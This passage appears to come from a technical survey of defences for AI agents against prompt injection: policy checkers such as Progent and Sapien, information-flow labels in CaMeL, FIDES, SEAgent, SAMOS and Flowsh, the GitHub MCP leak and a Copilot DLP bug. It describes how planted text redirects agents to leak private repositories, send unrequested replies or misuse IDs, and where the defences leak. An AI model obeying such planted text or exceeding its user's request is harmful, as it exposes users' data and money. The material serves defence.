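Conseca also cannot write a precise policy for a request such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", because the policy writer is not allowed to read the email. And it checks each call separately, so a policy that allows messages to a colleague does not limit how many the agent sends.

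### Policies that change during the task

Progent deals with the manager's email by updating the policy as the agent works. Each of its rules has this form:

E t when { conditions }, fallback f

E is either "allow" or "forbid", t is a tool, and the conditions apply to the tool's arguments. After a refusal, the fallback f can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. The check applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and refuses any call that matches neither.

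A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool documentation. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If it decides that an update is needed, it then reads the result and proposes a new policy. Planted text can influence the proposal at this point, so Progent compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

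A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical formulas, checks whether a proposal would permit any new call, considering all possible arguments. A proposal that does so needs approval, even if it blocks ten other calls that were previously permitted.

Suppose the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail to the messaging service Slack, so the agent needs approval to read mail and post messages. Once it has looked up the right Slack account, the policy narrows to allow posting only to that account, which requires no approval. If a planted message later leads the model to propose adding a tool for sending email, the solver flags the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

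Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in tool results. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. Both tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every new permission, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the low attack rates, which came from the model writing sensible policies. The first policy without updates reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every new permission, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

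*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may cause Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The solver ensures this cannot happen without the user's approval, but it doesn't help if the user approves everything. Progent also can't prevent harm that stays within the task's permissions, such as persuading an agent to book one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues left such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests.

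### Policies that remember earlier steps

The correct recipient and amount for a refund are in the transaction history, which the agent reads only after it has started work. Progent can insert them by having a model rewrite the policy. Sapien instead writes a policy at the start that refers to results the agent has not yet seen. Its language extends regular expressions, a standard notation for describing sequences:

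| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a . b | Call a, then b |
| a + b | Call either a or b |
| a* | Call a any number of times |
| a ∥ b | Do both, with their steps in any order |
| a@x | Save the call and its result as x |
| defer(g) | Write this part of the policy later |

A refund policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, save them, and then send money only if the recipient and amount match a saved payment. The language model that writes the policy also writes the test for a match, as short Python code. Because the model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, an attacker who plants text in the transaction history cannot change the test, though they can affect the data it checks.

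While the agent works, Sapien keeps a list of pairs (q, ρ), where q is a position in the policy and ρ is the set of saved results. The list can hold several pairs because a call can fit the policy in several ways. For example, a task might require one search for an invoice and another for a question from Bob. After two searches, it may be unclear which was which, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards a message, Sapien drops any pair in which that message is not the invoice. Sapien allows a call if at least one remaining pair permits it.

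Two features use a language model again after the work has begun. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a certain web page, the initial policy only allows the agent to fetch that page. A model then reads the page and writes the rest of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because the user has delegated the instructions to the page. That is reasonable if the user knows who can edit the page. A policy can also include a narrow yes-or-no question for a model to answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Planted text might cause the model to answer wrongly, but the policy's other conditions would still apply.

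Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that an attacker already had complete control of the agent, then asking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (949 attacks, four models) | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
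| Toolathlon (212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, so a list of allowed tools gives little protection. The researchers based the list on Conseca, but Conseca can also restrict the tools' arguments and would probably do better. These figures are not comparable with Progent's either, because in Progent's tests an attack also failed if the model ignored the planted text.

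Most of the attacks that got past Sapien (84% on Toolathlon) depended on the meaning of a text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a summary, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The attack uses the same tool and file as the legitimate task and changes only what the summary says.

Sapien made agents only slightly less useful. On AgentDojo, agents using it completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, and on Toolathlon their success rate was within 4% of the no-policy rate. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data, such as a policy written for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

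The main drawback is the added time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On the shorter AgentDojo tasks, the averages were 66–144 seconds with Sapien and 12–62 without, depending on the model, and writing the policy took up about two thirds of Sapien's time. A delay of a minute or more may be acceptable for a long job, but not for a quick question.

### A refund policy worked through

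Suppose an employee of an online shop gives an agent this request on Monday, 30 November: "refund last week's cancelled orders". In plain notation, a policy that remembers earlier steps might look like this:

```
ALLOW   list_orders(status, from, to)
        if status = "cancelled"
        and the cancellation dates are 23 to 29 November
        SAVE the result as CANCELLED

ALLOW   refund(order, amount, destination)
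        if order is in CANCELLED
        and amount = what the customer paid for it
        and destination = the card that paid for it
        and the agent has not already refunded it
        but ASK first if amount is over £500

REFUSE  everything else
```

The agent lists the orders and finds two: number 1041, for £60, and number 1042, for £640. A delivery note on order 1041, which the customer wrote, asks for the money to go to a different bank account. The agent might then propose these three calls:

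| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund order 1041, £60, to a new bank account | Refuse | The destination is not the card that paid |
| Refund order 1041, £60, to the original card | Allow | The call meets every condition |
| Refund order 1042, £640, to the original card | Ask | The call meets every condition, but the amount is over £500 |

A list of permitted tools would have allowed all three. If the agent tried to issue a refund before listing the orders, the check would block it, because nothing would yet be saved as CANCELLED. The policy depends on the shop's records, so if customers could edit the field that stores the payment card, the check on the destination would be worthless.

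The policy also depends on an interpretation of the request, which may be wrong. It covers orders that customers cancelled last week, but by "last week's cancelled orders" the employee may have meant orders placed last week and since cancelled. In that case, the policy wrongly blocks a refund for an order placed on Friday and cancelled this morning, and wrongly allows one for an order placed in October and cancelled last Wednesday.

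The request lacks the necessary information, so a more expressive policy language would not help. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien permits every action that fits an ambiguous request, and suggest that a future version could ask the user before writing the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise propose assistants that ask users about gaps in their requests. For this request, one question about the dates would be enough.

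### The GitHub MCP disclosure

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) shows what can happen when neither the token nor a policy limits an agent to its task. The researchers used the GitHub server that Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta, with repositories they had set up for the demonstration. The user asked only about the open issues in a public repository, but the agent had access to all of the user's repositories, including private ones. Text that an outsider had planted in an issue led the agent to read private repositories and publish details from them in the public one.

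Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code and said that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. The task needed access to one repository, but the agent had access to all of them. The simplest fix is a token limited to that repository, though the user then needs a different token for other work.

Invariant Labs also proposed a rule that depends on the agent's earlier steps. Once the agent has used one repository, the check refuses calls to any other for the rest of the session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the rule can be implemented without it. The rule would block some legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one repository to another. It also would not stop data from leaving through a different tool, such as a web browser.

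GitHub has since made several changes. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced scanning for secrets, such as passwords and keys, in tool calls that involve public repositories. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. For example, the private details in the demonstration included the user's salary and plans to move abroad, which a scanner for secrets would not catch. GitHub also recommended using tokens with the fewest permissions possible.

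In December, GitHub (2025) let users switch on only the tools they need and added a "lockdown mode" for public repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, this mode shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the repository's code. This blocks the route an outside attacker would use, but it also keeps the agent from seeing bug reports submitted by the public, which may be what the user wants it to read.

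### Judging claims of authority

Whether an action is proper sometimes depends on a claim in the material the agent reads, such as a statement that a manager has approved a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well current defences handle such claims, using 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, in which the sender either claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply or merely said that an automatic reply would be fine.

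The researchers first tried two classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to detect prompt injection. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random email with the false claim than to a random email without it. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, while guessing gives 0.5. These low scores are not surprising, because whether the assistant has authority depends on what the user said, and the classifiers saw only the email.

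They then gave the emails to two models that could send replies. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so neither model should have sent any. SecAlign is the same Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Sent a reply, email with false claim | Sent a reply, neutral email |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| SecAlign 70B | 88.2% | 85.1% |

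The safety-trained model did much worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have assumed simpler attacks, or may have assumed that no outside action was ever proper, an assumption that conflicts with a system that permits sending when appropriate. The false claim added only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Mostly, the models ignored the limits of the user's request. A policy based on that request would have prevented these replies by withholding the tool for sending mail, which a summary does not require.

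Both models are old. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied in fewer than 1% of a sample of 150 scenarios. But when an attacking model could revise its emails after seeing the responses, the attacker eventually succeeded in 96.7% of them, so good results on a fixed set of emails are weak evidence that a model can resist a persistent attacker.

### Why no fixed policy gets every claim right

If a policy is written only from the request, claims in emails don't affect it, even when they are true. Suppose the employee asks the agent to refund any order that a manager has approved, and a customer writes that the manager has approved order 1043. The claim may be true or made up. If the agent can't check, it has the same information either way.

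Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this situation to argue that no fixed policy can block every false claim without also blocking some true ones. Let p be the probability that the agent issues the refund, given what it sees. If the claim is false, the agent makes an error with probability p. If the claim is true, it makes an error with probability 1 − p. The two always add up to one:

p + (1 − p) = 1

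At least one of them must therefore be ½ or more. A policy that always refuses such claims or always accepts them is wrong whenever it refuses a true claim or accepts a false one.

The proof is sound, but it applies only when a proper case and an improper one look identical to the agent. It does not show that every system has such pairs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, without proof, that these pairs will become more common as agents work more independently.

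One reply is to check claims against records. If managers enter their approvals in a system that customers can't edit, the agent can check whether a manager approved order 1043. The two cases then look different to the agent, and the proof no longer applies. But each record can be used to check only certain claims. The approval system can't confirm, for example, that a parcel arrived broken.

The agent can also ask the user, who may know whether the manager approved the refund. This works best when questions are rare and the user has information that the agent lacks. A user who has seen only the same email can't judge any better than the agent whether the refund was approved.

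A third approach is to limit the damage from a wrong decision, since the proof covers only the number of errors, not how much each one costs. Suppose one in 50 of these claims is false, and wrongly refusing a true claim costs the shop £5 in staff time. For a refund of x pounds, accepting every claim costs an average of £0.02x per claim in undeserved refunds, while refusing every claim costs an average of 0.98 × £5 = £4.90. The two are equal when x = 245, so for smaller refunds the shop loses less by paying without checking the claim. For larger refunds, the agent should check a record or ask someone.

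The limit would need regular review, because dishonest customers might discover it. If half of all claims were false, the break-even amount would drop to £5. A cap on the total refunded to each customer would help, as would the rule that money can go only to the original card. This approach works for refunds because the shop can calculate the cost of each mistake and absorb the loss. It works much less well for disclosures, because nobody can take back a confidential contract once the agent has sent it to the wrong person.

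## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A policy on tool calls can limit who receives a message, but it usually doesn't track where the contents came from. An agent allowed to write to a supplier can use the same call to send a delivery date or a rival's prices. Information flow control addresses this with software that labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each tool call.

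### Labels and how they combine

The method dates from the 1970s. *SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that carry information from one request to the next, summarises two early models. In Bell and LaPadula's model, sensitive data must not flow to a destination that is not authorised to receive it. In Biba's model, untrusted data must not influence an action that needs reliable inputs. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave such rules a general form. Each piece of data has a label, an ordering of the labels determines which flows are allowed, and any two labels have a combined label that is just strict enough for both. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places two well-known agent defences, CaMeL and FIDES, in this tradition.

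A secrecy label can simply list the people who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data came only from sources the organisation trusts. When software combines two pieces of data, it keeps only the readers that both labels allow, and it treats the result as untrusted if either piece is. *APPA* (2026), another design for agents, writes the rule in one line:

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

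Here R is the set of permitted readers, and t is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. "Trusted" describes the source, so trusted data can still be wrong.

### A stranger's email and a payroll sheet

Suppose Hana in HR asks an assistant to summarise two items together, an email from a stranger and the payroll sheet. The email contains nothing secret, but an outsider wrote it. Only HR may read or edit the payroll sheet. The summary's label is

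(everyone, 0) ∧ (HR, 1) = (everyone ∩ HR, min(0, 1)) = (HR, 0)

Only HR may read the summary, and the system must treat it as if the stranger had written it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules that software can check against such a label. The secrecy rule lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision or the values in the call. The table shows how these rules apply to four calls the assistant might make next, assuming the company applies the integrity rule to payroll changes and mail but not to web searches or saved notes.

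| Next call | Rules that apply | After the email alone | After the payroll sheet alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note in HR's folder | Secrecy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search the web | Secrecy | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Send mail to an HR colleague | Both | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Change a salary | Both | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

The summary is subject to the restrictions on both sources. The system blocks the web search because the query might contain a salary, which the search company would see, and it blocks the salary change because the stranger's email might have prompted it.

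Blocking the message to the HR colleague seems harsh, since the colleague is allowed to read everything in the summary. The company could allow this message by requiring outgoing messages to satisfy at least one of the two rules, rather than both. But after reading only the payroll sheet, the assistant could then also send salaries to someone outside HR, because no outsider could have influenced that decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification. It assumes that the user intended the disclosure, so it doesn't protect against the assistant picking the wrong recipient by mistake.

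### Why labels spread through a language model

Software can track labels precisely through an ordinary program. If a line of code multiplies a price by a quantity, the total depends only on those two values. But a language model's output may depend on anything in its context window, and nobody can reliably tell which parts mattered. The cautious approach is to combine the labels of everything in the context and apply the combined label to everything the model writes.

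Labels combined in this way can only get stricter. Once Hana's assistant has read both items, the restrictions in the last column apply to every later call in the session, even if Hana only wants to email a colleague about lunch. *Trident* (2026) calls this problem label creep and proposes a design that tries to avoid it.

Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo with a single enforced label for the whole context. With no attacker present, the agent completed 20.0% of the Slack tasks, compared with 93.3% without checks. Some researchers try to identify the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone, which can produce a less strict label. CaMeL and FIDES instead keep restricted data away from the model that chooses the actions.

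### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program for the whole task. The reading model processes text from outside but cannot call tools. If a user asks the agent to send Priya a summary of Monday's meeting notes, the program might look like this:

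```
notes   = find_file("notes from Monday's meeting")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to="priya", body=summary)
```

The planning model writes all three lines of the program before anything opens the notes. Text planted in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a fourth line. A special interpreter runs the program and gives the summary the same label as the notes. It checks that label against the organisation's policies before sending the mail.

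*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only the paths its program already contains, although untrusted data may determine which of those paths it takes. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The plan was correct, but an attacker's text in the message caused the agent to use a different ID and give access to the wrong person. A label check could have required a trusted ID, but that would also have blocked the genuine request, because the daughter's ID came from a message too.

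Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the plan alone, without label checks, should prevent most of the attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests. The tests pair 16 tasks with nine attacks each, making 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a sensible plan for the task would never include. Label checks matter mainly for the other 47. However, in their own tests with the checks off, two attacks succeeded that the plan should have prevented. The planning model had been asked to read a file and follow its instructions, and it wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file requested.

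Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on two newer models with the checks on. It blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%) on each model, about half as many as without checks. Garby and colleagues have a competing system, and some of the attack runs did not finish. However, they cite a similar drop in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks before its developers turned on the policies and 8 afterward.

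Peters-Gill and colleagues tested only the separation of planning from reading, with label policies turned off, in a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. The newer models had little room to improve, since without this protection GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%.

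CaMeL also reduced the agents' success rate on a separate set of professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the study's authors also worked on CaMeL. For a strong model, then, protection against fixed benchmark attacks is a weaker argument for CaMeL than its guarantee, which still holds when an attacker keeps trying new wording.

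CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. Its planner writes code to handle each tool's results before seeing them, so someone has to document their exact format. *ToolFence* (2026) tested several defences and found CaMeL significantly slower than filters or protective prompts. CaMeL is slower because it has to write a program, run it in a restricted interpreter, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the reading model.

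CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program takes the branch that changes the variable. If a secret determines whether that branch runs, an unchanged variable can reveal the secret while carrying a public label. A blocked call can also reveal one bit of information, and retries could reveal more because CaMeL's labels do not cover the loop that retries failed programs.

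### FIDES: keeping data behind references

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work step by step, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data and gives the model only a reference name for it. For example, the model might receive an email's arrival time but only a placeholder for its body.

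The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool, and FIDES fills in the stored text together with its label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body. If the task needs a summary, the planning model can send the placeholder to an isolated model with no tools, and the summary comes back as another placeholder. The planning model can also open a placeholder, but the context then takes on the stricter label.

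Sometimes the planner needs only one fact, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight at most three. A policy can treat such a short answer as safe enough to act on. *Trident* similarly gives the planner a budget for what it may learn from untrusted data. These limits reduce a stranger's influence but don't remove it, since one false "yes" could still put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

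FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly to someone who is not allowed to read it. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the user, configuration and tool descriptions are trustworthy.

In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. Hiding data did not stop every attack, because the model could still open a placeholder and act on the contents. With the checks on, three attacks met the benchmark's criteria for success, but Costa and colleagues examined them and judged that none was a real breach. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack.

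| AgentDojo tasks | No checks | One label for the whole context | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where the policies let many tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o had trouble using the placeholders. On average, it completed 8 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, than the agent that used one label for everything. Both models are now old. The paper reports no running times, but each question to the isolated model adds a step.

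The labels in this test also relied on knowing where attacks would appear, which an organisation can't know in advance. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the test.

### SEAgent: following the path across tools and agents

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, lets the model read everything and keeps track of the route that information takes. It draws a graph in which every user, agent, tool and document collection is a point, and every transfer of information is an arrow. Someone labels the tools, agents and collections in advance. A tool's label has five parts:

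- whether it acts on something local, external or physical
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is trustworthy
- whether its output is personal

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the graph with a list of rules. In plain notation, one of the rules in the tests looks like this:

```
DENY  any path from tool A to tool B
      if A returns unchecked text from outside
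      and B writes or executes something
      of moderate or high sensitivity
```

The path can pass through any number of agents, so the rule applies even if one agent reads a web page and another deletes the file. SEAgent does not check whether the page influenced the deletion. This makes it as cautious as labelling the whole context, but it clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each request. When a later request needs earlier material, a model selects the stored entries and SEAgent restores their arrows in the graph.

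The rules give predictable results if the labels are right. But SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, whereas most policy checks refuse by default. If an organisation forgets a rule, the calls that rule would have blocked go through without warning.

The design assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents escalate only when an adversary prompts them. Its rules would still stop some unprompted mistakes, because they depend only on the path the data takes. But none of the published rules applies if an agent reads a trusted company file that contains nothing personal and then deletes the wrong record.

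SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The researchers compared it with IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in its own compartment under a separate model while a central model plans the work. They measured usefulness on a third benchmark, API-Bank.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
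| Successful attacks through retrieved documents, InjecAgent | 50–80% | 43–55% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more tools | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Legitimate two-tool tasks flagged as attacks | Not applicable | 18.3% | 0% |
| Average time, two-tool tasks | 10.4 s | 34.1 s | 11.2 s |

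IsolateGPT defended poorly against attacks in retrieved documents when the documents went to its central model, which is not isolated. When the documents went to an isolated compartment, 3% to 6% of the attacks succeeded.

The SEAgent usefulness figures in the table come from runs without its memory. In a separate test with memory on, its correctness on two-tool tasks was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent, although it was slightly higher than that agent's on one-tool tasks and 11 points higher on longer ones. One-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used about a third more tokens. In longer conversations among several agents, memory reduced token use by 32% to 39%, but those runs had the policy rules switched off. The evidence that SEAgent stops one agent from misusing another's permissions is a single case, in which it kept a web search agent from getting a door-lock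 agent to open a door.

### SAMOS: labelling tools at an MCP gateway

Many organisations buy agents whose planning they cannot change. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), places the labels outside the agent. Its system, SAMOS, is a gateway that all MCP tool calls pass through. Each tool has a high or low label for the secrecy of what it reads and another for the secrecy of the places it writes to. The gateway tracks the session's level and refuses calls that would break the organisation's flow policy.

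Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the GitHub disclosure, in which a public issue led an agent to publish private material. Reading the public issues sets the session to low. The gateway then blocks the agent from opening a private repository, so nothing private enters the context. This is stricter than the classic secrecy rule, which would let the agent read the private repository but then stop it from writing to the public one. A user who wants to consult private code while fixing a public bug would need the classic rule.

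The example also shows a problem with labelling whole tools: GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" is right for it. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the secrecy of each file, or splitting the tool into a public one and a private one. Someone has to make that change and label every tool by hand.

SAMOS assumes that the tools behave honestly, and its guarantee covers only calls that go through the gateway. It does not label data by trustworthiness, so it would not stop a stranger's text from changing a record if no secret data moved. Ntousakis worked through only this one case and did not measure attack rate, usefulness or overhead. Its main attraction is that an organisation can add SAMOS without altering the agent.

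### Labelled commands on a current model

Agents increasingly work through a computer's shell, the program that runs typed commands. A command can copy a secret file or send it to a website without the contents ever entering the context window, so labels on the context alone would miss the transfer. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) extends the labels to files and network connections. The system records which files a command opens and which sites it contacts, and combines their labels. It checks file changes before applying them and network requests before sending them.

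They tested it on GPT-6.2 Sol with 17 office and programming tasks, each run three times. In the attack tests, they assumed that once planted text reached the model, an attacker controlled everything it wrote. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

| Protection | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 100% |
| Fixed limits modelled on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 7.7% |
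| Strict fixed limits | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent but not on its commands | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% |

Flowsh's completion rate varied sharply with the kind of data involved. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and secret data, like Hana's summary. With a simulated approver who never made a mistake, that rose to 21 of 27. An organisation can therefore expect labels to interfere little with most work, but should plan for human decisions on tasks that combine untrusted and secret data.

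Flowsh took 22% longer and used 46% more tokens than the unprotected setup in the unattended runs. Kim and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, designed the tasks themselves. Flowsh gives everything from one website the same label, which is crude for a site such as GitHub, where both colleagues and strangers post.

### Who assigns the labels

All these guarantees depend on the labels, and few organisations have labelled their data well enough. Software can infer some labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, though they acknowledge that somebody may have shared it more widely. They also mention relabelling a document as trusted after a detector finds no prompt injection in it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

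Ji and colleagues used a language model to propose labels, which people then corrected. In their usefulness tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so planted text could then reach a health record. Making an exception for those two actions and having the user confirm the details would be safer.

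Some tools will have no label. *APPA* keeps a list of the unlabelled sources that have contributed to a session, and is designed to allow a call only if it would also be allowed once someone had labelled them. Kim and colleagues give an example of a simpler default, which treats an unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. An organisation can start with this default and label the sources its agents use most.

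### What an agent's choices reveal

Labels are easier to keep attached to data than to decisions based on that data. Suppose an agent looks at a salary and then books one of two meeting rooms, depending on whether the salary is above £50,000. The booking contains no payroll data, but anyone who sees it and knows the rule learns whether the salary is above £50,000. Each choice between two options can reveal up to one bit, so seventeen such choices could identify any whole-pound salary up to £131,071, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072.

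FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which does not cover this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues chose it because the stronger guarantee would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Their choice is reasonable for most office work, since an accidental leak of this kind is small. An organisation can handle very sensitive records in a separate session that has no tools with publicly visible effects.

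### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Agents cannot complete some requests without letting outside text determine their actions. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to see the data before it could choose its tool calls. This was true of 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

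Garby and colleagues handle these tasks with an explicit step, called endorsement, that marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted. The planning model has to write this step into the program before it sees the data, so a reviewer can find every place where the program relaxes the rule. They used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that without endorsement, untrusted data can influence trusted results only by affecting whether the program finishes.

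Attacks on their agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, and it completed ordinary tasks about twice as often as CaMeL did with its checks on. In both failures, the agent was asked to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. An attack also succeeded on the same kind of task in CaMeL's original evaluation, though CaMeL's designers considered that case outside the system's scope. Labels can show that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but not whether the bill is genuine. This is a practical example of the limit that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved for claims an agent cannot check.

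Planted text can still distort a summary, but the label lets the software warn the reader that the summary draws on text from outsiders.

### A label that one path ignored

Even correct labels and sound rules don't protect data where the software fails to check them. In Microsoft 365, an organisation can label an email as confidential and set data loss prevention rules that keep Copilot from processing it, but in early 2026 a fault let Copilot Chat summarise such emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the fault's discovery to 21 January and gives Microsoft's tracking number, CW1226324. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reported on 20 February that Microsoft had confirmed the fault.

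A code error caused Copilot to pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Inboxes were not affected, although TechRadar notes that sent replies presumably included the incoming messages they answered. Copilot already had permission to read the user's mailbox, so once the label check failed, nothing else stopped it from using the emails. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* reports that Microsoft fixed the error with a configuration update for enterprise customers worldwide.

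Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is a fair answer about access, because the emails were the user's own. But the organisation had used the label to keep Copilot from processing the text at all. This restriction is useful because text in a context window can end up in a document or message for someone else. Microsoft's statement implies that this did not happen here, but also concedes that Copilot did not work as intended.

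The check also has to cover every place where labelled material is stored. Microsoft extended label-based blocking in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to files in any storage location, including the user's own device, as described in a separate notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*. An administrator can look for remaining gaps by putting a harmless labelled file or message in each folder and storage location the agent can reach, then asking the agent what each one says.

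## Confining the agent and choosing what a person approves

An organisation can limit the damage from a missed label or a mistaken policy by restricting the agent's environment. If that environment contains no payroll file and cannot connect to outside servers, the agent cannot send payroll data to a stranger, whatever it reads or decides. The table shows the main limits of this kind.

| Limit | Escalation it prevents | What it leaves open |
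|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or container | Reaching the rest of the user's computer, or another user's data | Damage to anything the user shares with it |
| Restricted files | Opening files the task doesn't need | Misuse of the files it does need |
| Credentials held by a broker | Copying a password or token for use elsewhere | Misuse of the account through permitted calls |
| List of approved network destinations | Sending data to any other server | Sending data through a service on the list |

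### Separate machines and restricted files

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can read, change or contact. The operating system can apply these restrictions to a single program. A container also gives the program its own set of files, but it usually shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine is more isolated because it has its own operating system.

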